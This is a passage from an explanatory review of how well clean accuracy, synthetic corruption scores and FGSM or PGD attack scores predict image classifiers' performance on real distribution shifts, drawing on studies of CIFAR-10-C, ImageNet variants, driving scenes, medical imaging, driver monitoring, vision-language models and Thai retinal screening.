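Now shift the data. The mean becomes αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1, and the standard deviation becomes γσ. Substituting these into the formula gives

Φ⁻¹(acc′) = (α/γ) · Φ⁻¹(acc) + (β/γσ) · w·Δ

The first term is a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. The second term differs between classifiers, but a random direction in high dimensions is almost at right angles to w. This makes w·Δ typically about 1/√d, or 0.018 for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. With α = 0.7 and γ = 1, a classifier with 95% accuracy on the original data gets about 87.5% on the shifted data, and one with 90% gets about 81.5%, whatever method produced it.

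The formula may also explain why attack scores don't follow such a line. An adversary who knows the classifiers can point Δ directly against one of them, which makes w·Δ equal to −1, about 55 times its typical size. The same Δ may hardly affect another classifier with different weights, so two models with equal clean accuracy can have very different accuracy on the shifted data. Miller and colleagues compare this to what happens under adversarial attacks. An ordinary change of camera or country isn't chosen to target a particular classifier.

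### Where the line breaks

On CIFAR-10-C, clean accuracy explained 99% of the variation in fog accuracy and 94% for brightness, but only 44% for Gaussian noise. For these models, a fog score therefore adds almost no information to clean accuracy. A noise score does add information, although it may concern only noise. Adversarially trained networks would probably have much lower fog accuracy than their clean accuracy predicts, given how much more accuracy they lose in fog than on clean pictures.

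Miller and colleagues traced the problem with noise to a mismatch between how photographs and noise vary. Photographs vary far more in some directions than in others, while independent noise on each pixel adds the same variation in every direction. Yin and colleagues described the same mismatch in terms of frequencies. When Miller and colleagues used noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10 pictures, clean accuracy explained 93% of the differences in accuracy on the noisy pictures. For every corruption, the relationship between clean and corruption accuracy was also closer to a straight line on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR-10-C, but they leave the reason open.

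The linear relationship between accuracy on the original images and accuracy on new ones can fail for real photographs too. Camelyon17 is a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, and the task is to tell whether a patch contains tumour. Among models with 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at a new hospital ranged from about 50%, the level of guessing, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread, nor did pretraining on ImageNet. Strong augmentation narrowed it. The hospitals differ largely in how they stain and scan the tissue, and testing on images from the training hospitals does not show which models depend on the stain.

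On wildlife camera photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different linear trend at new camera sites from models trained only on the wildlife pictures. The fit was also much tighter for the pretrained models (R² of 0.88, compared with 0.54 for the others). On the satellite images, pretrained models followed the same trend as models without pretraining. Miller and colleagues conjecture that pretraining on ImageNet helps a network handle varied viewpoints, which is useful for wildlife cameras but not for satellites that always look down.

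Clean accuracy is the best first estimate of how a model will do on new photographs of a familiar kind, but it can be badly wrong when the equipment changes. A buyer has no formula for predicting which case applies. They can find out by testing several models on a sample from the new source and checking whether the models rank in the same order as they did on clean accuracy.

### Evidence that corruptions do predict

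Other studies have found better agreement between synthetic and natural tests. Some of this evidence comes from Taori and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-R, Hendrycks and colleagues' collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of 200 ImageNet classes. Networks trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which distort ordinary training pictures, had a ρ of 11.2 points on ImageNet-R. One adversarially trained model had a ρ of 22.7 and was also 5.7 points more accurate than before, so it met both criteria for a useful technique. Renditions often lack realistic texture, and both kinds of training make fine detail a less reliable clue, which may explain why they help on ImageNet-R but not on ImageNetV2.

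Blur is another case where a synthetic test seems to work. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, cite earlier work in which robustness to synthetic blur was highly predictive of robustness to real blur. They asked whether a better choice of corruptions would also predict robustness to less closely related changes.

They started from 40 corruptions and measured how much each pair overlapped. Two corruptions overlap if training on one also helps with the other. Let G(i→j) be the gain on corruption j from training on corruption i, where the gain is the rise in the ratio of corrupted to clean accuracy. Then

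overlap = max( 0, ½ · [ G(1→2)/G(2→2) + G(2→1)/G(1→1) ] )

Suppose the ratio for blur rises by 0.20 after training on blur and by 0.10 after training on noise. The ratio for noise rises by 0.30 after training on noise and by 0.06 after training on blur. The overlap is the average of 0.10/0.20 and 0.06/0.30, which is 0.35.

A clustering program then sorted the 40 corruptions into six groups, putting those with similar overlaps together. Five of the groups are easy to interpret: spatial changes, blurs, lighting, fine-grained artefacts and colour distortions. As a check, Laugros and colleagues measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost on each corruption. The losses on two corruptions had a mean correlation of 0.67 when both came from the same group and 0.10 when they came from different groups.

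They assembled thousands of random test sets from these groups and correlated the models' accuracy drops on each set with their drops on real images. The last column gives the lower and higher result for two existing benchmarks, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. ImageNet-P measures how often a model's answer changes across a sequence of slightly different pictures.

| Real test set | 6 corruptions, 2 groups | 6 corruptions, 6 groups | 18 corruptions, 6 groups | Existing benchmarks |
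|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 0.667 | 0.701 | 0.729 | 0.561 and 0.642 |
| ImageNet-R | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.707 | 0.437 and 0.565 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.651 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.511 and 0.641 |
| ObjectNet | 0.695 | 0.757 | 0.796 | 0.807 and 0.823 |
| ImageNetV2 | 0.691 | 0.751 | 0.785 | 0.857 and 0.920 |
| Mean | 0.668 | 0.716 | 0.748 | 0.650 and 0.702 |

Six corruptions drawn from six groups predicted accuracy on real photographs better than six drawn from two groups, and adding more from each group helped further. The mean correlation was 0.740 for 12 corruptions spread evenly over the six groups, but 0.680 for the most lopsided sets. An average that includes three kinds of noise but only one colour change is therefore a poorer guide than an even mix. However, the existing benchmarks did better than the balanced sets on ImageNetV2, and Laugros and colleagues could not explain why.

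### Real snow, fog and night

The closest match between corruptions and real conditions comes from driving scenes. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) studied semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They tested networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary weather, both on 15 synthetic corruptions at the middle severity and on ACDC, which contains real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow.

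The score was mean intersection over union (mIoU). The intersection over union for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the human labeller assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it, and mIoU is the average over classes. Average mIoU on the synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with mIoU on ACDC, which Agnihotri and colleagues call very strong. They conclude that researchers do not need to photograph bad weather.

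Their results for single conditions do not support so broad a conclusion.

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The networks' ranking on synthetic snow predicted their ranking on real snow well, although the two kinds of snow look different to a person. Accuracy on synthetic fog explained only about 12% of the variation in accuracy in real fog, and synthetic frost was a better predictor. The brightness corruption makes pictures lighter, so it is an odd choice to represent night. The average of 0.759 would give a car maker a reasonable guide to performance in snow but a poor one to performance in fog.

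Agnihotri and colleagues correlate mIoU under synthetic corruption with mIoU in real bad weather, and do not report any correction for clean performance. A network that segments clear street scenes better will probably also do better in both conditions. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark with 76 trained segmentation networks, supports this suspicion. It found a positive correlation between clean performance and performance on the worst corruption on the scene collection ADE20K. Correlating clean mIoU on Cityscapes with mIoU on ACDC would be a simple check. If that correlation were also about 0.76, the corruption test would have added little to the average result.

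More realistic corruptions might improve the match for fog. Real fog hides a distant lorry more than a nearby one, and camera movement blurs near objects more than far ones. 3D Common Corruptions, which Kar and colleagues published in 2022, account for these effects by using the depth of the scene. In *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH*, object detectors, which draw boxes around objects, ranked similarly on the 2D and 3D corruptions. But they failed almost completely on a few of the 3D ones, including motion blur and fog, despite reasonable results on most corruptions. The detector tests included no real bad-weather pictures, so they do not show whether the 3D versions better predict accuracy on real photographs.

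### How both sides can be right

Laugros and colleagues report correlations of 0.857 and 0.920 between existing synthetic benchmarks and ImageNetV2, while Taori and colleagues report 0.24 for corruptions. The main difference between the studies is which quantities they correlated, and four invented networks illustrate the effect of that choice.

| Invented network | Clean | Corrupted | New photographs | ρ, corrupted | ρ, new |
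|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 70% | 35% | 57% | 0 | 0 |
| B, ordinary | 76% | 42% | 64% | 0 | 0 |
| C, ordinary | 82% | 52% | 71% | 0 | 0 |
| D, trained on corruptions | 76% | 52% | 64% | +10 | 0 |

Across the four networks, corruption accuracy and accuracy on new photographs have a correlation of 0.84. This correlation comes entirely from clean accuracy, which predicts accuracy on the new photographs perfectly here, so it isn't good evidence for the corruption test. Network D gained ten points on corruptions and none on new photographs. It ties with C on corruption accuracy but is seven points worse on new photographs.

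Using accuracy drops, as Laugros and colleagues do, does not solve the problem. The three ordinary networks lose 35, 34 and 30 points on corrupted pictures and 13, 12 and 11 on new photographs. These drops have a correlation of 0.94, although none of the networks has any effective robustness. Laugros and colleagues say that models must have comparable clean accuracy for their drops to be compared, and that theirs do. But their models range from a ResNet-18 to a large ResNeXt-101 pretrained on extra data, so clean accuracy probably played some part.

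A raw correlation is enough for choosing among finished networks, although clean accuracy may work just as well and is easier to measure. Judging whether noise training is worthwhile requires the corrected correlation, because the training may raise only the corruption score.

The match between the synthetic corruption and the real shift also matters. ImageNetV2 doesn't have unusually high levels of fog or noise, so resistance to them has little chance to help. ACDC consists of bad-weather photographs, and synthetic snow did predict real snow there. The fog result shows that a shared name is not enough, so a synthetic corruption needs at least one comparison with real pictures of the condition before it can replace them. Hardly any studies both match the condition and correct for clean accuracy, which would show most directly whether corruption accuracy adds anything.

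### Models trained on pictures from the web

The standard models that Taori and colleagues tested were trained on ImageNet's fairly tidy photographs, so they had not been trained on noise or heavy blur. Many recent models are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures scraped from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that ImageNet-C no longer tests such models on unfamiliar data, because the web is full of blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. A high ImageNet-C score may mean that a model generalises well, or only that its training data included similar corruptions.

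They support this in three ways. They searched LAION, a large public collection of web pictures, for the names of the corruptions and easily found similar-looking images. Models trained on web pictures also do well on ImageNet-C, and their scores differ little. Finally, they measured the distance between picture collections by comparing the features a network extracts from each. ImageNet-C was about 40 from LAION, while their own new test was about 70 from it.

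The new test, LAION-C, uses six distortions that rarely occur on the web. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other photographs, and another redraws it in short vertical lines. Li and colleagues reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as dog, boat and chair, so that they could compare networks with people. The 19 people in their laboratory averaged 47.0%, and the best person scored 55.2%. The best network scored 67.5%, while a ResNet-50 with 81.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet scored 19.9%.

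Clean accuracy predicted accuracy on these distortions only roughly. Three networks with ImageNet accuracies between 85.4% and 85.6% scored 36.4%, 42.2% and 47.1% on LAION-C. ImageNet-C rankings were also imperfect predictors. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, Kendall's rank correlation between ImageNet-C and LAION-C was 0.66. If there were no ties, about 83% of all pairs of models were in the same order on both tests. Leaving out the weaker models probably lowered the correlation, since very good and very poor models are easy to tell apart on any test.

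LAION-C doesn't show which score predicts accuracy on real photographs, because its pictures are also edited, and more artificially than those in ImageNet-C. It measures how well a model handles unfamiliar distortions, but a model can learn them. After further training on these distortions, one large network improved from 51.2% to 93.6% on the vertical-lines distortion, so the test stops being useful once training sets include such pictures.

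Whether the network saw a corruption during training also matters less to some users than to others. If a delivery company's cameras produce motion blur, the corruption score still describes the network's accuracy on blurred pictures, whether it learned from blurred images on the web or generalized without them. The score is misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the network will handle conditions nobody tested.

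### FGSM is the least tested predictor

None of these studies uses FGSM accuracy to predict accuracy on unedited photographs. The closest evidence is Taori and colleagues' result for PGD. That result may not apply to FGSM, because the two attacks can rank ordinary networks very differently.

FGSM accuracy might even have the higher raw correlation with accuracy on new photographs, because on undefended networks it partly reflects the general quality of the design. Clean accuracy reflects that too, so the correlation alone would not justify running the attack. To show that FGSM adds information, a study would have to compare its scores with effective robustness on several natural test sets, across both ordinary and adversarially trained models. It should also include networks that collapsed during single-step training, because their FGSM scores are misleadingly high.

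## Studies in medicine, driving and vision-language systems

Most of the tests so far used general collections of photographs. Someone choosing a classifier for a hospital or a car has a narrower question, because they know roughly what the pictures will show, what is likely to degrade them and which mistakes are serious. Recent studies have used these scores to test systems that classify medical images, classify images of drivers' eyes or answer questions about pictures.

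### Medical images: the score that remains and the share that remains

Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero (2026), in *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, measured the clean, corruption, FGSM and PGD performance of the same four networks, each with fewer than a million parameters. They used seven collections from MedMNIST, a benchmark of small medical images such as blood cells, chest X-rays and retinal scans, and trained on 50 pictures per class. One of the networks, ZACH-ViT, is Angelakis's own design, a small transformer that gets no information about where each patch lies in the picture. Another, ABMIL, learns how much weight to give each part of a picture.

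The corruption score averages results under noise, blur, brightness and contrast changes, JPEG compression and blanked-out areas, at three severities each. The attack scores average results at four limits, from 1/255 to 8/255, and PGD takes 10 steps. All the scores use macro-F1 for tasks with several classes and AUC for two-class tasks, rather than plain accuracy. Macro-F1 combines missed cases and false alarms for each class and weights all classes equally. AUC is the chance that the network gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

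Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero ranked the networks on each collection and averaged the ranks, with 1 as the best.

| Network | Clean | Corruptions | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZACH-ViT | **1.57** | **1.57** | **2.00** | 2.29 |
| TransMIL | 1.71 | 2.00 | 2.43 | 2.86 |
| Minimal-ViT | 3.43 | 3.29 | 2.57 | 2.86 |
| ABMIL | 3.29 | 3.14 | 3.00 | **2.00** |

ZACH-ViT has the best rank on the first three measures and the second best under PGD. ABMIL is last under FGSM but first under PGD, because its scores barely fell under the stronger attack while the others' scores fell more. On images of abdominal organs, ABMIL moved from last to first with a score of 0.065 under both attacks, because the other three dropped from between 0.067 and 0.073 under FGSM to between 0.049 and 0.060 under PGD. These scores are all very low and close together, and an average rank exaggerates such small differences.

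The study also reports what share of its clean score each network keeps. By this measure, ABMIL looks most robust under every kind of change. It kept 96% of its clean score under corruptions, 31% under FGSM and 30% under PGD, while ZACH-ViT kept 92%, 23% and 18%.

On blood-cell images, ABMIL kept a larger share of its clean macro-F1 under FGSM, but ZACH-ViT still scored higher. ABMIL fell from 0.232 to 0.110, keeping 47%, while ZACH-ViT fell from 0.597 to 0.152, keeping 25%. The gap between them was much wider on corrupted images, where ZACH-ViT scored 0.559 and ABMIL 0.214. A laboratory that wants its cells identified correctly should choose by the score under attack or corruption rather than the share of the clean score kept.

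A network can even keep a high share of its clean score because that score was already no better than guessing. On the retinal scans, which fall into four classes, random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 0.25. ABMIL scored 0.219 on clean scans and 0.217 on corrupted ones, so it kept 99% of its clean score.

Dividing the corrupted score by the clean score is also misleading for AUC, because random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not zero. ABMIL's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.804 to 0.753 under corruptions. The corrupted score is 94% of the clean one, but the model kept only 83% of its margin over guessing, which fell from 0.304 to 0.253.

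Angelakis and Gomez-Barrero ran each network with five random seeds but did no formal significance tests, and they warn that the differences between the top networks are often small. In the text, they name ABMIL as the best network on blood cells under FGSM, but it comes last in their table. They consider the corruption result the most useful in practice because blur, compression and scanner differences are more likely to cause failures than an attacker is. This is plausible, but they give no counts of real failures. They also say that the benchmark cannot replace silent deployment testing, in which a system processes real patients' images without affecting their care.

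### Driver monitoring: a small amount of noise changes the ranking

Drowsiness monitors in cars need to detect whether the driver's eyes are open. In *Beyond aggregate scores*, Florez-Zela (2026) trained six small networks for this task on infrared eye images from 26 people and tested them on 9,377 images from five others. All six did well on clean images, with macro-F1 between 0.957 and 0.979.

Florez-Zela then added mild Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. MobileNetV3-Large, which had the highest clean score, now classified every open eye as closed, and its macro-F1 fell to 0.461. ShuffleNetV2 failed in the same way. DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, still scored 0.969, and fell only to 0.809 at the strongest noise level. Blur and brightness changes lowered scores much less, so an average over all three kinds of corruption would understate the effect of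 noise.

Plain accuracy would have made the collapse look mild, because 8,028 of the 9,377 test images show closed eyes and a classifier that always answers "closed" is right 85.6% of the time. Macro-F1 reveals the failure because it gives the open-eye and closed-eye classes equal weight.

A single accuracy figure does not show which kind of mistake a driver monitor makes. A monitor that classifies every open eye as closed would sound constant false alarms, while one that classifies closed eyes as open could miss a sleeping driver. Under moderate noise, EfficientFormer-L1 classified nearly every eye as open.

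Florez-Zela also tested the networks, without retraining them, on 107,350 video frames of 14 people in natural surroundings. The table shows four of the six networks. For the last two columns, he retrained each network on the new data, measured the share of each class it recognised under 21 corrupted conditions, and timed it on a Jetson Nano, a small embedded computer.

| Network | Clean macro-F1 | Macro-F1 on new data | Lowest share of a class recognised | Time per pair of eyes |
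|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV3-Large | **0.979** | 0.603 | 18.2% | 23.6 ms |
| DeiT-Tiny | 0.975 | **0.777** | **30.5%** | 52.7 ms |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.963 | 0.555 | 16.2% | 46.9 ms |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 0.957 | 0.207 | 0% | **12.7 ms** |

The gap in clean scores was about two points, but it grew to 57 points on the new data, where ShuffleNetV2 misclassified 81% of open eyes as blinks. Retraining on the new data raised its macro-F1 by 0.48. It also raised the share of blinks the network missed, the error that matters most for detecting drowsiness, by 10.7 percentage points.

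Colour caused part of the failure on new data, because the networks had learned from infrared images, which have none. When Florez-Zela removed the colour from a matched set of 77,119 frames, MobileNetV3-Large's score rose from 0.547 to 0.776, overtaking DeiT-Tiny's, which rose only from 0.744 to 0.759. Which network scored higher therefore depended on a preprocessing step that a corruption benchmark would normally leave out.

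Florez-Zela required in advance that a network process 95% of eye pairs within 33.3 milliseconds and recognise at least half of the examples in each class under every corrupted condition. None of the six networks met both requirements. Ranking them by a weighted total would still have produced a winner, because speed can offset missed blinks. Florez-Zela describes the 50% limit as a tool for comparison and not a safety standard, so even a network that met both requirements would need much more testing.

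The evidence is limited because the clean test covers only five people, each network was trained once, and the new data are labeled for blinks, while the training data are labeled for closed eyes. The study also includes no attacks, so it cannot show whether an FGSM score would have predicted any of these failures.

### Why an average can miss the failure that matters

Vision-language models take a picture and a written question and reply in words. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested such models on 133 altered versions of each picture, made from 49 kinds of change. In its main comparison, nine models answered 869 multiple-choice questions from the MMBench benchmark.

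For each change, the study divides the loss of accuracy by the model's visual gain, which is how much its accuracy rises when it can see the picture at all:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − accuracy on altered pictures) ÷ (clean accuracy − accuracy without pictures)

Multiplying a model's average relative error by its visual gain gives its average loss in percentage points. The table compares that average with the loss under the single worst change.

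| Model | Clean accuracy | Average loss (points) | Worst loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 1.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 1.9 | 26.3 |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 2.1 | 33.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 2.8 | 32.1 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 3.5 | 30.5 |

Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B have the same clean accuracy and almost the same average accuracy loss, but their worst losses differ by 7.6 points. Molmo2-8B also has a smaller average loss than InternVL3.5-4B but a larger worst loss. Strong upsampling, which enlarges an image by calculating new pixels, caused the worst loss for all nine models.

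The average stays small because each change counts for only one part in 133. A loss of 33.9 points under one of them adds about 0.25 points to the average. What a user experiences depends on how often each condition occurs:

accuracy in use = sum over c of w(c) · accuracy under condition c

Here w(c) is the share of the user's pictures with condition c, counting "unaltered" as a condition. The benchmark average sets every weight to 1/133. If an app strongly upsamples every picture before passing it to Molmo2-8B, that condition has a weight of 1 and accuracy is 54.5%. The model would score 40.0% without seeing any pictures. If the app upsamples one picture in ten and leaves the rest unaltered, accuracy falls by 3.4 points.

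The worst loss also depends on which changes the researchers included. This one came from enlarging the pictures, so a user whose software never does that can ignore it. The worst loss is most useful as a reason to check whether the change that caused it can occur in practice. Sampling error on 869 questions is only about one point, so it cannot explain a loss this large.

Averaging over severities has a similar problem. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered the nine models' accuracy by 8.1 points on average, while extreme darkening lowered it by 1.6. For the Qwen models, the loss from glass blur fell from 7.0 points at the mildest level to 4.1 at the strongest. In 30% of the cases Saxena and colleagues checked, a stronger version of a change did less harm than a weaker one, so testing only at the highest severity would miss some failures. Saxena and colleagues suspect that glass blur and resampling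 disturb the small patches into which these models divide a picture, but they did not test this.

Even under a single corruption, the drop in accuracy is a net figure, because some wrong answers become right. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, compared individual answers from 13 models before and after corrupting the images. Across all models and corruptions, 12.0% of answers changed from right to wrong and 4.8% from wrong to right, so accuracy fell by 7.2 points. Someone who has learned which questions a system handles well would therefore see more of those answers become wrong than the drop in accuracy suggests.

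Sui and colleagues also found that the model with the highest clean accuracy lost the most. Qwen2.5-VL fell from 66.7% to 55.2%, while Falcon2 fell only from 44.1% to 40.1%. As with ABMIL, the weaker model lost less, but Qwen2.5-VL was still 15 points ahead on corrupted pictures. The researchers picked questions whose answers corruption tends to change, and they warn against reading their results as failure rates in ordinary use.

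### Corruptions chosen for a particular job

If the weights decide the result, it makes sense to test only the corruptions that a job is likely to involve. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, built a tool that does this from a written description of the job. The language model GPT-4o reads the description and picks suitable corruptions from a fixed list. The researchers ran this step ten times for each of six jobs and kept the corruptions GPT-4o picked in most runs. It chose brightness, contrast and rotation for every job, and added clouds for satellite pictures and grid-shaped distortion for factory inspection.

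In a comparison of three models that match pictures to written labels, CLIP was the most robust overall. SigLIP did better in certain specialised areas, which a single general ranking would not have shown.

Many users have plenty of pictures from their own cameras but no correct labels for them. For this case the tool measures how often a corruption c changes the model's answer:

flip probability = P[ f(c(x)) ≠ f(x) ]

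This needs no labels, so a factory could run it on last week's photographs. But like the consistency score for language models, it doesn't measure whether the answers are right. The corruptions were also chosen using a language model's estimate of what is likely, not from a count of what the cameras produced. The medical task is to recognise the type of scan, such as a dental X-ray or a mammogram, which is much easier than finding disease in it.

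Some systems need to be tested under conditions that image filters can't produce. *AgentHijack* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents nine everyday disturbances for programs that operate a computer from screenshots, including pop-up windows, a changed screen resolution and a lost network connection. In their examples, a program clicked on pop-ups that were not covering the button it needed, and kept trying to work without a network. Accuracy on blurred screenshots would not reveal either problem.

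### A retinal-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if the damage isn't caught in time. Thailand has about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only around 200 retina specialists, so automatic screening could help a lot there. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) tested an algorithm on 25,326 gradable retinal images, meaning images clear enough to judge, from the national screening programme.

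For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used a deep-learning system to detect diabetic eye disease. They found that conditions in and around the clinics affected both the system's performance and the nurses' work. Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* describes it as one of the first published studies of this kind.

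Before the system was introduced, according to Beede and colleagues, a nurse assessed every image and then sent it to an ophthalmologist, and nurses varied in how well they could judge the images. The benefit of a classifier depends partly on what it replaces, so a network with the same accuracy could help one clinic much more than another.

*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports a field trial of a deep-learning system in the Thai screening programme from December 2018 to March 2020. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safeguard. Among 7,651 patients, the system was 94.7% accurate at detecting disease that threatened sight. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%), for reasons that included ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as disease.

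None of the three scores counts an ungradable image as a failure. Suppose a system rejects 100 of 1,000 patients' images as ungradable and classifies 95% of the rest correctly. Only 855 of the 1,000 patients get a correct automatic result. The 100 patients whose images were rejected may need a new photograph or a trip to a specialist. Rejecting a bad image can still be the right decision, because a guess could miss the disease.

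Standard corruption tests require the classifier to label every image, however poor, so they do not measure its decision to accept or reject an image. A test for a screening system would need to report how many images the system rejects at each severity and how accurate it is on those it accepts. If accuracy were reported alone, a system could raise it simply by rejecting more patients.

### How real attackers behave

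FGSM and PGD assume an attacker who can compute the network's gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues looked for such attackers together with people from industry and could not identify one. They summed up their view as "real attackers don't compute gradients".

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about network intrusion detection systems. It argues that an outsider has no access to a deployed system's gradients, and that simple, blind changes to the traffic are more practical. The argument applies only partly to image classifiers, because an attacker without gradient access can use images made to fool another neural network. Such images worked against some of the audited defences.

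The failure to find these attackers is also limited evidence, because victims may not notice a successful attack and companies have reasons to keep quiet about those they do notice. The known cases are weak evidence in the other direction. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from the public catalogue MITRE ATLAS. In some cases the attackers were academics with no wish to do harm, and in others the attack would not have achieved what a real criminal wants.

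The 2020 paper *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* points out that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples, and that it is unclear how the standard model of an attack applies to vision systems in use. Someone who expects attacks should therefore first consider what an attacker could gain and what they can access. If an attacker can only show a camera printed pictures, a test with printed pictures is more informative than an FGSM score, as the ballot experiment showed.

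Worst-case tests can still be useful, because an attacker who gains access to a network can run PGD as easily as a researcher can, and a security team may want to prepare for that. But the evidence weakens the case for treating FGSM accuracy as an estimate of how often a classifier will fail in daily use.

### The missing link to recorded failures

The benchmark studies score many models but do not record failures in use. The Thai field trial measures performance on real patients, but it covers only one system, so it cannot show whether higher scores go with fewer failures. Neither kind of study therefore provides the direct evidence needed to choose between the three scores, although the driving tests with real snow and fog come closer.

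A useful study would measure the clean, corruption and FGSM accuracy of several classifiers, then run them on the same stream of pictures without acting on their outputs. Experts would label a random sample of the pictures, including some that the classifiers rejected. The researchers could then check which score best predicts the classifiers' failure rates, and whether corruption or FGSM accuracy improves the prediction once clean accuracy is known.

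Such a study would need about 8,000 labelled pictures per classifier to tell a failure rate of 5% from one of 6%, assuming separate samples and the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Testing them all on the same pictures would reduce that number, because the comparison then depends only on the pictures where the classifiers disagree. The study would also need more than two or three classifiers, because a score could rank so few correctly by chance.
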